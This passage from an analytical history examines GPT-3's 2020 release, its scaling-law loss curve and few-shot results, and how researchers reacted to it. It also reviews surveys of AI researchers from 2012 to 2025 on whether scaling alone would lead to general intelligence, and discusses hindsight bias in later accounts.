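The scaling-laws paper is therefore strong evidence of what OpenAI believed but only weak evidence of a general consensus. Google had the computing power and had used a good deal of it on Meena, but its researchers had published no comparable work predicting how much a language model would improve if it were made 100 times larger.

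## GPT-3's release and the reaction to it, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, four months after its paper on scaling laws. OpenAI had tested whether the loss would keep falling along the same curve in a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2, and whether a model that large could pick up new tasks from its prompt. Anyone who had read the scaling laws paper could forecast the loss, but almost nobody had forecast the new abilities specifically enough for the forecast to be checked.

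### The design and the loss

GPT-3 kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged, apart from a way of saving computation in some of its layers. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, to compare sizes. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they cut from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled better writing. They drew more heavily on sources they trusted, so training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web pages.

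OpenAI meant to remove the test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, OpenAI rescored GPT-3 on the questions that showed no overlap with the training text. Most scores barely changed, so memorised answers probably explain little of GPT-3's performance on these tests.

The loss behaved as expected. The curve in the paper is

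loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%. The exponent is almost the same as the −0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues had published in January, and the new models extended the trend by another factor of 100 in compute with at most a slight departure from it.

Gwern's widely read *The Scaling Hypothesis* overstated this improvement. It said that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but those two numbers use different logarithms. The 3.3 is GPT-2's perplexity of about ten converted with base-2 logarithms, while the 1.73 comes from putting GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days into OpenAI's formula above, which uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was 2.30, so the loss fell by about a quarter.

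Even that comparison uses losses on different collections of text. OpenAI tested both GPT-2 and GPT-3 on one shared text, an old newspaper collection called the Penn Treebank, with no extra training. Perplexity fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3, a 16% reduction in loss.

If anything, the correction helps Gwern's argument. Gwern asked what reducing the loss by another 30% might bring, given how much had come from halving it. By the formula, a further thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by 28%, which in consistent units is slightly more than the fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Nostalgebraist, who was arguing against Gwern, also quoted the 50% figure in 2021 without correcting it.

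### Learning from the prompt

In 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model, which means training it further on thousands of examples of one task. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3. They put 10 to 100 solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continued the text. They also tried giving it a single example, or only an instruction.

A test in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, shows why OpenAI's researchers thought the model was learning something from the prompt. They inserted random punctuation marks or spaces between the letters of common words and asked GPT-3 for the original words. It recovered 8% of them with only an instruction, 45% with one example, and 67% with many examples. Web pages seldom contain such puzzles, so the model had probably not been trained on them.

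Results on other tasks varied a good deal with size:

| Task, with examples in the prompt | Smaller versions | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | About half right at 13 billion | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | Under 10% at 13 billion | 80.2% |
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | Above the old record of 68.0% at 2.7 billion | 86.4% |
| Word analogies from a US college entrance exam | More than 10 points lower at 13 billion | 65.2% |
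| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI, third round) | Chance, about 33%, at every size | Almost halfway from chance to the record |

College applicants had averaged 57% on the analogies. In another experiment, people tried to distinguish short news articles written by the models from real ones. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model, 55% with the 13-billion-parameter one and 52% with GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing.

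GPT-3's arithmetic impressed people most, because text prediction seems an odd way to learn to add. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculating rather than recalling an answer. But the improvement over smaller models may look more sudden than it was. The next-largest model was 13 times smaller, so nobody could tell at what size between the two the ability had appeared, and the test gave no credit for nearly correct answers.

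Earlier in 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had used LAMBADA to argue against further scaling. They pointed out that doubling the size of the best model had raised its score by only 1.5 points, and concluded that further expansion of hardware and data "is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted this and replied that the path still looked promising. Their reported gain of 18 points overstates the benefit of scaling, because about ten of those points came from giving the model examples that showed it should supply exactly one word. Without examples GPT-3 scored 76.2%, a gain of eight points for a model ten times larger, which is still more than Bisk and colleagues had reason to expect.

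GPT-3 did badly on other tasks. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. No version of GPT-3 could spell words backwards. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which Google's T5 had nearly matched people, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT at 69.0 and far below the record of 89.0.

Brown and colleagues called it "plausible" that learning from the prompt would improve with scale, since the loss did, and they built GPT-3 to test this. GPT-2 had offered only weak evidence, correctly answering 4% of the questions in a set of real Google searches. GPT-3 answered 30% with examples in its prompt. So OpenAI had predicted the direction of the change, but no curve showed how much arithmetic a model of 175 billion parameters would be able to do. Gwern asked whether anyone had predicted the result quantitatively and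 answered, "Not that I know of."

### OpenAI's doubts and the delay

Brown and colleagues, who included Amodei and Sutskever, wrote in the GPT-3 paper that scaling pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits" and would probably have to be combined with a different approach. They gave three reasons. The training objective gives every token the same weight, however important it is. A useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as make predictions. A model trained only on text also lacks any experience of the physical world, and GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. The paper's suggested remedies were learning the objective from people, fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and adding images.

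This passage puts the paper closer to the weak scaling hypothesis than to the strong one. One reason to discount it is that OpenAI wrote the paper so as to avoid hype and included the model's weaknesses partly for that purpose, according to Toby Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation on how researchers release AI models. Still, the doubts look sincere, because OpenAI went on to spend money on the remedies that the paper had proposed. It released systems combining text and images in January 2021, and a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences a year later.

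OpenAI also held the paper back. A senior member of the company told Shevlane that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out", and that delaying publication was one of the few things OpenAI could do about the risks of AGI, although a few months hardly counted. The same person described the wait as nerve-racking, because another group might publish first. Someone inside OpenAI therefore thought in early 2020 that a rival might be close to the same result, which is evidence against the idea that nobody else believed in scaling.

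In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier guessed that GPT-3 had finished training in October 2019. He allowed about three months for testing and writing, and estimated that OpenAI deliberately waited about four more before publication. If he is right, OpenAI trained GPT-3 before publishing its scaling laws and before Microsoft announced its 17-billion-parameter model in February 2020. The steady growth in model sizes described in the GPT-3 paper is based on publication dates. When OpenAI committed to 175 billion parameters, the largest comparable published model was probably NVIDIA's, at 8.3 billion, so the actual increase was about twentyfold.

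### May: "just a bigger GPT-2"

OpenAI published no blog post and held no press launch for GPT-3. According to Gwern, the announcement "appears to have sunk almost without a trace", apart from some dismissive remarks.

In the fullest of the early criticisms, a post from late May, nostalgebraist called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and said that several research groups had been enlarging transformers in the same way ever since GPT-2. Part of the complaint was that the name GPT-3 would lead people to expect as big a step as the last one, and nostalgebraist wanted to prevent the hype.

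The discussion under the post is a rare record of what interested people thought in the first days, before they had used the model. One commenter defended the paper, saying that GPT-2's makers had predicted that larger versions would be more capable and more general, and had now tested and confirmed this. Another accused nostalgebraist of hindsight bias, arguing that the results seemed unsurprising only because the blogger had never made a concrete prediction that they could contradict. Nostalgebraist replied that the obvious prediction would have been that fine-tuned models would beat few-shot learning, and they had indeed stayed ahead on most tasks.

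Gwern later described "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper" as the consensus view of the time, but it was not the consensus on the forum where the post appeared. Readers there downvoted it so heavily that one of them protested that it was civil and well argued. Many of these readers had worried about advanced AI for years, so they were hardly typical of machine learning researchers. Still, their votes show that GPT-3 had an enthusiastic audience before OpenAI let anyone try the model.

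### Summer and autumn: people try the model

That summer OpenAI began letting selected users send GPT-3 prompts over the internet. They posted the results, and the reaction changed completely. After a week of trying it, Gwern called GPT-3's writing "creative, witty, deep, meta, and often beautiful" in *GPT 3*, a collection of samples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University, mistakenly says that OpenAI unveiled GPT-3 in July 2020. For many people that was when GPT-3 arrived, although the paper had been public for weeks.

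People who read the GPT-3 paper saw different evidence from people who used the model. Gwern thought that nothing in the ordinary benchmark scores would lead a reader to expect the jokes, parodies and working code that users were getting. Nostalgebraist, who had used the word "disappointing", came to a similar view. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger explained that the word had referred to the paper and not the model, and compared judging GPT-3 by its few-shot scores to judging a brilliant alien by an IQ test it had taken while blind drunk and playing eight games of chess.

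A few-shot score depends both on whether the model can do the task and on whether it can work out from the prompt what the task is. Larger models are better at both, so a rising score doesn't show how much they have improved at the task itself. Scores also depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. On the test of word meanings where GPT-3 had scored no better than chance, one user closed half of the gap to fine-tuned models just by rewriting the prompt. This undermines nostalgebraist's earlier argument from flat curves, since some of those curves were flat because the prompts were poor.

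On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT, which was 500 times smaller. It was unclear whether GPT-3 could do far more than these tests measured or whether most of its extra size had helped very little. Nostalgebraist wrote that no amount of prompting could settle the question, but later added a note saying that researchers had since found a better way to test.

Prominent people expressed varying mixtures of admiration and scepticism. *MIT Technology Review* called GPT-3 "shockingly good—and completely mindless". The philosopher Annette Zimmermann used that line to introduce nine philosophers' responses in *Philosophers On GPT-3*. Altman said in July that the hype was "way too much". Geoffrey Hinton joked that, extrapolating from GPT-3, the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters. (That number is 2 to the power of 42, and 42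 is the answer in Douglas Adams's novel.) In August Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's blunders under the headline claim that it had no idea what it was talking about.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote in October that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like building high-altitude aeroplanes to get to the moon. Like Chollet a year earlier, he accepted that bigger models would bring gains but rejected the claim that scaling them was the route to intelligent machines.

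Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google Brain, was more tentative. Her essay *The Hardware Lottery*, published in September 2020, four months after GPT-3, argues that some research ideas win because they suit the available hardware, not because they are better. She thought deep networks might be one of them. She wrote that it was still unclear whether feeding them ever more data and computation was sustainable, and that treating them as the only way forward was "a risky bet" because brains work so differently.

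In December 2020 the main machine learning conference gave the GPT-3 paper one of its three best paper awards. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop with participants from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere. They found it "remarkable" that GPT-3's abilities came merely from enlarging the model and its data, and several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. One participant compared the work to running a particle accelerator, as Sutskever had in a private 2017 memo.

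### What surprise can show

How much GPT-3 surprised people helps show whether they already believed in scaling. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post had put about 60% on the claim that language models could be scaled up before the paper, and about 90% afterwards. The commenter had known the earlier results but "didn't quite believe it, deep down", and had suspected a hidden catch.

In odds, that is a move from 1.5:1 to 9:1, so the commenter treated the result as six times likelier if scaling works than if it doesn't. A shift that large means the person had not been sure beforehand, because someone who started at 95% and read the evidence the same way would have gone from 19:1 to 114:1, which is only a rise to just over 99%.

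In early 2020, Gwern had suspected that the scaling curves were bending, based on half a dozen large models including Meena, T5 and Turing-NLG, and had thought that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. Gwern was an outsider who followed this research closely and wanted scaling to work, so these doubts carry particular weight as evidence that people were not generally confident the curves would hold.

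However, the workshop participants and the AI Index were struck by few-shot learning, and Gwern was surprised partly by the model's size, which depended on OpenAI's budget. Nobody quoted here was astonished that a bigger model predicted text better. A person could have fully accepted the gains and predictability claims and still been amazed that GPT-3 could add numbers. People could also be impressed without accepting the route claim. In the same discussion, a commenter who admired the paper gave only about a 10% chance that merely scaling up existing designs would lead to AGI.

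A lack of surprise is harder to interpret, because it might mean that someone had expected the result or that they had never thought about it enough to expect anything else.

### The models that followed

It took about eleven months for another organisation to announce a model of GPT-3's size that used all its parameters on every input.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
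| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | May 2020 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, China | 200 billion | April 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | August 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | NVIDIA and Microsoft | 530 billion | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 |
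| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 |

DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but kept it private for a year, so the announcement dates in the table overstate how far DeepMind was behind. It had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after the GPT-3 paper.

This weakens Gwern's argument from the lack of published rivals by 26 October 2020. Gwern concluded in the same essay that neither laboratory was likely to have something similar "brewing away", but DeepMind began training Gopher within weeks. A laboratory's published models reflect what it believed up to a year earlier, which Gwern should have recognised from OpenAI's own delay.

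*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that Gopher achieved the best results to date on most of 152 tasks. Size helped most with reading comprehension, checking facts and recognising abusive language, and less with logic and mathematics. DeepMind called language modelling "a step towards intelligent communication systems", a much weaker claim than that scale was sufficient. Building Gopher was consistent with holding only the weak scaling hypothesis.

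Meta's OPT-175B was the only model in the table that set out to copy GPT-3, and it took 23 months. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, more than double Gwern's figure, and that computing for the whole project cost about $49 million, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. OPT-175B's final run cost about $1.7 million because others had since released better chips and software. Smaller groups were held back mainly by a lack of money and experienced engineers. DeepMind and Google had both but, according to the same study, mostly lacked the insight that such models would be so useful.

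### "They had predicted it all along"

In the May 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern accused researchers of rewriting their own views. According to Gwern, they first scoffed at GPT-3 as a waste of money, but by 2022 they found it "boringly obvious" that scaling worked and wondered who could have doubted it.

Psychologists call this pattern hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. In a classic experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they really had, because knowing the outcome had changed their memory.

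So Gwern's charge is plausible, but Gwern named nobody. To test it we need people who said something before May 2020 and something afterwards.

Marcus argued in 2018 that deep learning alone would not reach general intelligence. He repeated this about GPT-3 in August 2020, and in March 2022 he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He never claimed to have predicted GPT-3, though one can accuse him of stubbornness, or of shifting to new examples as models began to handle the old ones.

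LeCun's position hardly changed either. For years he had compared intelligence to a cake in which learning from raw, unlabelled data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and learning from reward is the cherry. GPT-3 fits this analogy well, and Gwern wrote that the cake layers were "finally rising". Yet in 2020 LeCun dismissed scaled-up language models as a path to intelligence, and in a June 2022 paper he still argued that scaling them would not be enough.

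Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, looks like a better candidate. In December 2019 he said that the field had in many ways hit the wall, and less than three years later his company released its own version of GPT-3. But in July 2020, while complaining about GPT-3's prejudices, he publicly called it "surprising and creative", so he wasn't claiming to have predicted it.

Demis Hassabis argued in 2017 that AI researchers should look to the brain for new algorithms, and in 2021 he co-authored the Gopher paper. His laboratory's spending had changed a great deal in between. He changed his conduct in response to evidence, as a scientist should, and the paper's modest claims for language modelling don't contradict his earlier argument.

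Nostalgebraist comes closest to what Gwern described, because the blogger offered a prediction only after seeing the result. But the blogger's record is fairly honest. Nostalgebraist wrote enthusiastically about GPT-2 before GPT-3 existed, never claimed to have doubted that loss would fall, and later marked which of the original criticisms no longer seemed right.

None of the five critics fits the charge well. Gwern may have been right about anonymous remarks on social media, where much of the scoffing took place, but these critics mostly kept their old opinion about general intelligence while conceding that the models were good. In a 2022 essay, Gwern called scaling "still a minority paradigm", and few language researchers polled that year thought scale could solve practically every important problem in their field. If most researchers still rejected the route claim, they can't have been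 pretending they had always believed it. They were presumably calling the gains claim obvious, and many of them really had accepted that claim before GPT-3.

Believers in scaling are also open to hindsight bias. Gwern admitted to being surprised by GPT-3 and knew of nobody who had predicted it quantitatively, yet in the same essay marveled at "how unsurprising and easily predicted all of this was" to anyone who had listened to the right people, such as Moravec, Legg and Sutskever. Moravec had forecast cheap hardware, and Sutskever had expected self-play to be a key path to AGI. After a prediction comes true, it is easy to identify the people who made it and forget what else they predicted.

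Written forecasts are the obvious protection against this, but they were scarce. In December 2020 Gwern complained that almost no researcher would go on record about what models with a trillion parameters or more could do. The 2022 essay did list predictions for the next two years, and Gwern later added notes on how they turned out. One was that the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. Gwern marked it as the most important wrong prediction on the list.

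## What surveys of AI researchers show, 2012 to 2025

Few AI researchers ever put a forecast about scaling in writing, but several groups have surveyed many of them, both before GPT-3 and since. The published results of three earlier polls, from 2012–13, 2016 and 2019, don't directly show whether researchers thought scaling would lead to general intelligence. Those polls covered when machines would match people and what had helped so far. A 2022 survey of language researchers included a direct question about whether bigger versions of existing methods would be enough, so part of the case about earlier opinion has to be inferred from later answers.

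### Approaches that "might contribute"

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports on a questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent to 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013. They received 170 replies (31%). They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to developing it. Respondents could choose as many of the 17 options as they liked.

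Respondents chose cognitive science most often (47.9%). Algorithms taken from neuroscience and integrated cognitive architectures, which combine separate components for abilities such as memory and planning, each got 42.0%. Artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%, while 32.5% of respondents chose a method not yet known.

Neural networks, hardware and data, the three ingredients of scaling, each drew respectable support, but the three most popular options all involved learning from the mind or the brain. The percentages add up to about 474, so the average respondent ticked nearly five boxes, and someone who ticked hardware probably ticked several others as well. At most 35.5% can have chosen all three ingredients, and the true figure could be far lower. Even those respondents said only that each might contribute. This question comes closest to measuring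 whether researchers saw scaling as the path to advanced AI, but it measures a much weaker belief.

The sample was also unusual. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. This may matter less than it seems, because the groups' answers about approaches differed significantly on only one option, copying a whole brain into software, which was ticked by 46% of the general-intelligence group and none of the most cited authors. But Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to get people thinking before they gave a date, and wrote that the options were "not of much significance". The poll is good enough to show that in 2013 hardware and data were more than fringe answers, but not the most popular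 ones.

### How much each input had mattered

In May and June 2016, the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. About a fifth of those invited replied, 352 people in all. Some of the questions, set out in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), asked how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been over the past decade with less of one input. Each person who got these questions answered them for three of five inputs. The group repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 with newer authors from the same conferences and received 738 replies to the whole survey, a 17% response rate (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The percentages below are median estimates of the progress lost.

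| Imagined change over the past decade | 2016 | Replies in 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing costs fall fivefold instead of twentyfold | 50% | 64 | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training datasets | 40% | 71 | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 71 | 25% |

These answers are only indirect evidence on the gains claim. Four years before GPT-3, the median respondent already thought the field would have made only half as much progress if computing costs had fallen more slowly. This suggests that researchers saw value in computing power. But cheaper computing also lets people run more small experiments, so a researcher could give a high figure without thinking that any single model should be bigger.

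The five medians for 2016 add up to 210%, so the figures are not shares of the credit. The total can exceed 100% because the inputs depend on one another. For example, a new algorithm may be useless without chips fast enough to run it, in which case losing either the algorithm or the chips would lose the same progress.

The ranking is not very secure either. In the hardware scenario, costs fall fivefold instead of twentyfold, which leaves computing four times as expensive at the end of the decade as it really was, whereas the other scenarios only halve something. The 2016 wording also gave 75% as an example answer for hardware, but only 20% for algorithms, datasets and funding, and people's answers tend to move towards a number they have just seen. Both differences would have raised the hardware figure, so algorithms might have come first in a fairer comparison.

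Between 2016 and 2022, hardware and data each rose by ten points while researchers and funding each fell by five. One would expect this direction of change if GPT-3 had moved opinion towards scale, but the change is modest and the samples are small. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is easily possible on a scale from 0 to 100, the median of 64 answers would have a standard error of about four points, and the 2022 median has its own error. The "past decade" also covered different years in the two surveys. In 2016 it began well before the deep learning boom, while in 2022 it fell almost entirely within it. Someone whose opinions had not changed could have given hardware a higher figure because the later decade had used more of it.

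A third round in October 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), received 2,778 replies from researchers who had published at six venues, a response rate of 15%. Respondents again rated cheaper computing as the input that had mattered most, while algorithms fell from joint first in 2016 to joint last with researcher effort. This is the clearest shift towards scale in any of these surveys. Yet respondents thought that all five inputs had contributed substantially, and Grace and colleagues read the fairly even spread as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress. So many answers were exactly 0% or 100% that they also suspected some people had misunderstood the question.

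### Forecasts on the eve of GPT-3

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-timed survey, which ran mainly in September and October 2019, seven months after GPT-2's release and more than seven months before the GPT-3 paper. The researchers contacted 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors, heard back from 524 (20%), and used 296 responses in their forecasts. The questions were about dates rather than methods, so the survey measures none of the four claims directly, but it does offer an indirect test of the route claim.

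In 2019, after GPT-2's release, respondents to a survey by Zhang and colleagues saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey when both were analysed in the same way. The date did not move closer even though the 2019 definition was easier to satisfy. It required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human, while the 2016 definition required every task. Zhang and colleagues also put the original definition to 49 people who had answered in 2016. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people, the change could be due to chance. If many researchers had concluded from GPT-2 that general intelligence was now a matter of building bigger models, they would presumably have expected it sooner than before, because training runs had been growing so quickly.

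Expectations about language, meanwhile, had changed a lot. In 2016 researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, but in the 2019 survey that date was 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress with transformers may explain the change. Respondents had apparently noticed what the new language models could do but still did not expect general intelligence any earlier. This is consistent with believing that scaling brought gains but not that it was the route to advanced AI.

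There are two reasons to be cautious about treating these forecasts as evidence of what researchers thought about scaling. First, a person can believe in scaling and still expect a long wait, as Hans Moravec did. Second, forecasts for individual milestones shift between surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later.

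Forecasts changed little after GPT-3. The year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the summer of 2022. It then dropped to 2047 in the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. These figures use Grace and colleagues' method, which combines individual forecasts differently and so gives a slightly different figure for 2016.

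### The question put directly, in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022, asking whether they agreed with a series of contested statements. The results include only people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. Of the 6,323 who qualified, 327 (about 5%) responded.

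Only 17% agreed with the statement that larger versions of existing methods, with all the data and computing power that might become available by 2100, would be enough to deal with "any important real-world problem or application" in the field. This is the route claim restricted to language. The word "any" makes it a demanding version, since someone who expected scaling to solve most but not all important problems should have disagreed.

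A weaker claim, that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI, drew 57% agreement. Since only 17% thought scaling was enough even for language, at least roughly 40% must have seen large models as progress towards AGI but doubted or had no view on whether existing techniques would be enough. This view is close to the weak scaling hypothesis.

A much larger share, 72%, said the field was focusing too much on scaling up models. This is evidence about the spending claim, or at least about research priorities, but not necessarily evidence of doubt that scaling works. People who agreed were also more likely to think that private firms had too much influence over the field (a correlation of 0.43) and that the carbon footprint of large models was a major concern (0.38). A university researcher could be quite sure that bigger models perform better and still dislike that only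 a few companies can build them.

Unusually for a survey, Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
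| The field should take more from neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

The 30-point gap in the top row was the largest in the survey. The way people gave their guesses could explain it, so it doesn't necessarily show that language researchers had badly misjudged one another. People chose one of five bands, such as 40–60%, and those with no idea would tend to pick the middle one. Enough of these guesses would pull any average towards 50%. Every guess in the table is closer to 50% than the true figure, except in the last row, where the true figure was already 50%.

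Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, though. Exactly half of the respondents agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar, would be necessary for some important problems, but the average guess was at least 12 points too low. These guesses erred away from the middle and toward scale. Respondents also expected "hardware and data scaling" to be their peers' most popular answer about where the next decade's most influential advances would come from, but the top answer was "problem formulation and task design", with 33%. So language researchers did think their field believed in scaling more than it did, even if the full 30 points exaggerates the error. Respondents who said they were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

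### A consensus that people could misremember

Hindsight bias makes people misremember their own earlier opinions, but the gap between 17% and 47% suggests that a false history could also arise from accurate memories. A researcher who thought in 2022 that about half the field believed in scaling could honestly report that impression years later, even though it was wrong at the time.

Misjudging what colleagues believe could also distort the written record. Michael and colleagues point out that researchers may spend effort defending a view they think is provocative when most of their colleagues already share it. A sceptic of scaling who felt outnumbered would write as though most of the field believed in it. Someone who later read several such papers could easily conclude that most of the field did, when most of it agreed with the sceptics. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers,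 whose surveys of their own profession inspired Michael and colleagues' survey, suggest that a field's received wisdom may rest on what most of its members think the majority believes.

Social media probably contributed, because a fairly small group could shape everyone's sense of the general mood. Three quarters of the respondents followed research on Twitter or posted about it, but only 18% posted routinely. Papers about very large models were also getting a lot of attention, and Google had announced PaLM only a month before the survey opened.

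This explanation is seriously limited because nobody measured such a gap before GPT-3. By 2022, two years of argument about large models had given people plenty of reason to overestimate support for scaling. In 2019 they might have judged it accurately or underestimated it. The finding therefore helps explain why someone might recall that "everyone" believed in scaling in the early 2020s. It should also make us wary of anyone's unaided impression of what the field thought, but it can't show that people in 2019 were mistaken about their colleagues.

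This does little to weaken the evidence for the claim about gains. Baidu's researchers were also describing other people's opinions when they wrote in 2017 that people "widely believed" in more data and larger models. But companies were already paying for the data and chips, and the 2016 survey recorded researchers' own estimates of what these had achieved.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, convened a panel of 24 researchers who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). An accompanying survey drew 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% company employees (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). In the survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches to reach AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

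Of all the surveys, this one most directly tests whether researchers see scaling as the route to advanced AI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, makes the result sound narrower than it was, since the question covered current AI approaches in general. The panel listed long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events among the missing capabilities.

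If 76% thought success unlikely, at most 24% thought it likely or a toss-up. That is close to the 17% in 2022, although the two surveys asked different questions of different people. In both, most researchers rejected the idea that scaling existing methods would be enough, even after seeing GPT-3. If a majority had accepted that idea in 2019, many of them must have abandoned it just as the evidence for it was getting stronger. That could have happened, but nothing in the 2019 forecasts suggests that researchers thought they had found the path to advanced AI.

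AI has since advanced much faster than the forecasts of 2016, 2019 or 2022 implied. That counts against the forecasters' judgement, but it doesn't change what they believed when they answered. A historian who used later progress to fill in missing opinions would be showing hindsight bias.

### Who answered, and who held the budgets

These surveys can be compared only roughly, because small changes in wording have large effects on the answers. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year when machines would have an even chance of beating humans at every task, and the answers put it 17 years away. Other people were asked for the probability by certain years, and their answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about all tasks, but 2116 when it was about automating all occupations. By comparison, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys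 the all-tasks forecast moved by 13 years and the all-occupations forecast by 48. Nobody has published a similar check on the questions about scaling, and the 17% might have been a good deal higher if the statement had said "most problems" instead of "any important problem".

Low response rates are less of a problem for that result than they seem. For the guess of 47% to have been correct about all 6,323 language researchers, about 49% of those who didn't respond would have had to agree, nearly three times the rate among those who did. The known biases in the sample don't clearly suggest a higher figure either. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only about 35% of the members of the field's main association, and they were much more likely than Europeans to think that a language model could understand language. People who thought so also tended to have more faith in scaling, so the 17%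 might well have been lower with fewer Americans. However, Asian researchers were badly underrepresented, and their views could have shifted the figure in either direction.

A harder problem is that the surveys mostly reached academics and gave every respondent equal weight. Academics made up 73% of the language researchers and about two thirds of the AAAI sample. Researchers who answered Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey were more likely to work in universities than those who didn't, and their publication records were less influential. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

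This bias is moderate when the surveys are used to measure what most researchers believed, but the surveys are close to useless for predicting what the leading laboratories would do. If Sutskever, Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all answered in 2019, they would have made up about 1% of the forecast responses, although they had a say over a large part of the computing power then used for general AI. A laboratory needed its managers and funders to agree before it trained a very large model, but it could go ahead while three quarters of the field thought the idea would fail.

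## How much credit GPT-3 deserves for the push to scale

If GPT-3 hastened the push to scale, it did so by changing the minds of a few people who controlled very large budgets. Other work, earlier or later, could also have changed their minds. Credit could go to whoever found that error falls along a regular curve as models are scaled up, whoever showed what a model far along that curve can do, whoever persuaded other laboratories to follow, or whoever committed the money. OpenAI has some claim to all four, but not all of its credit belongs to GPT-3.

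### Baidu, OpenAI and the regularity

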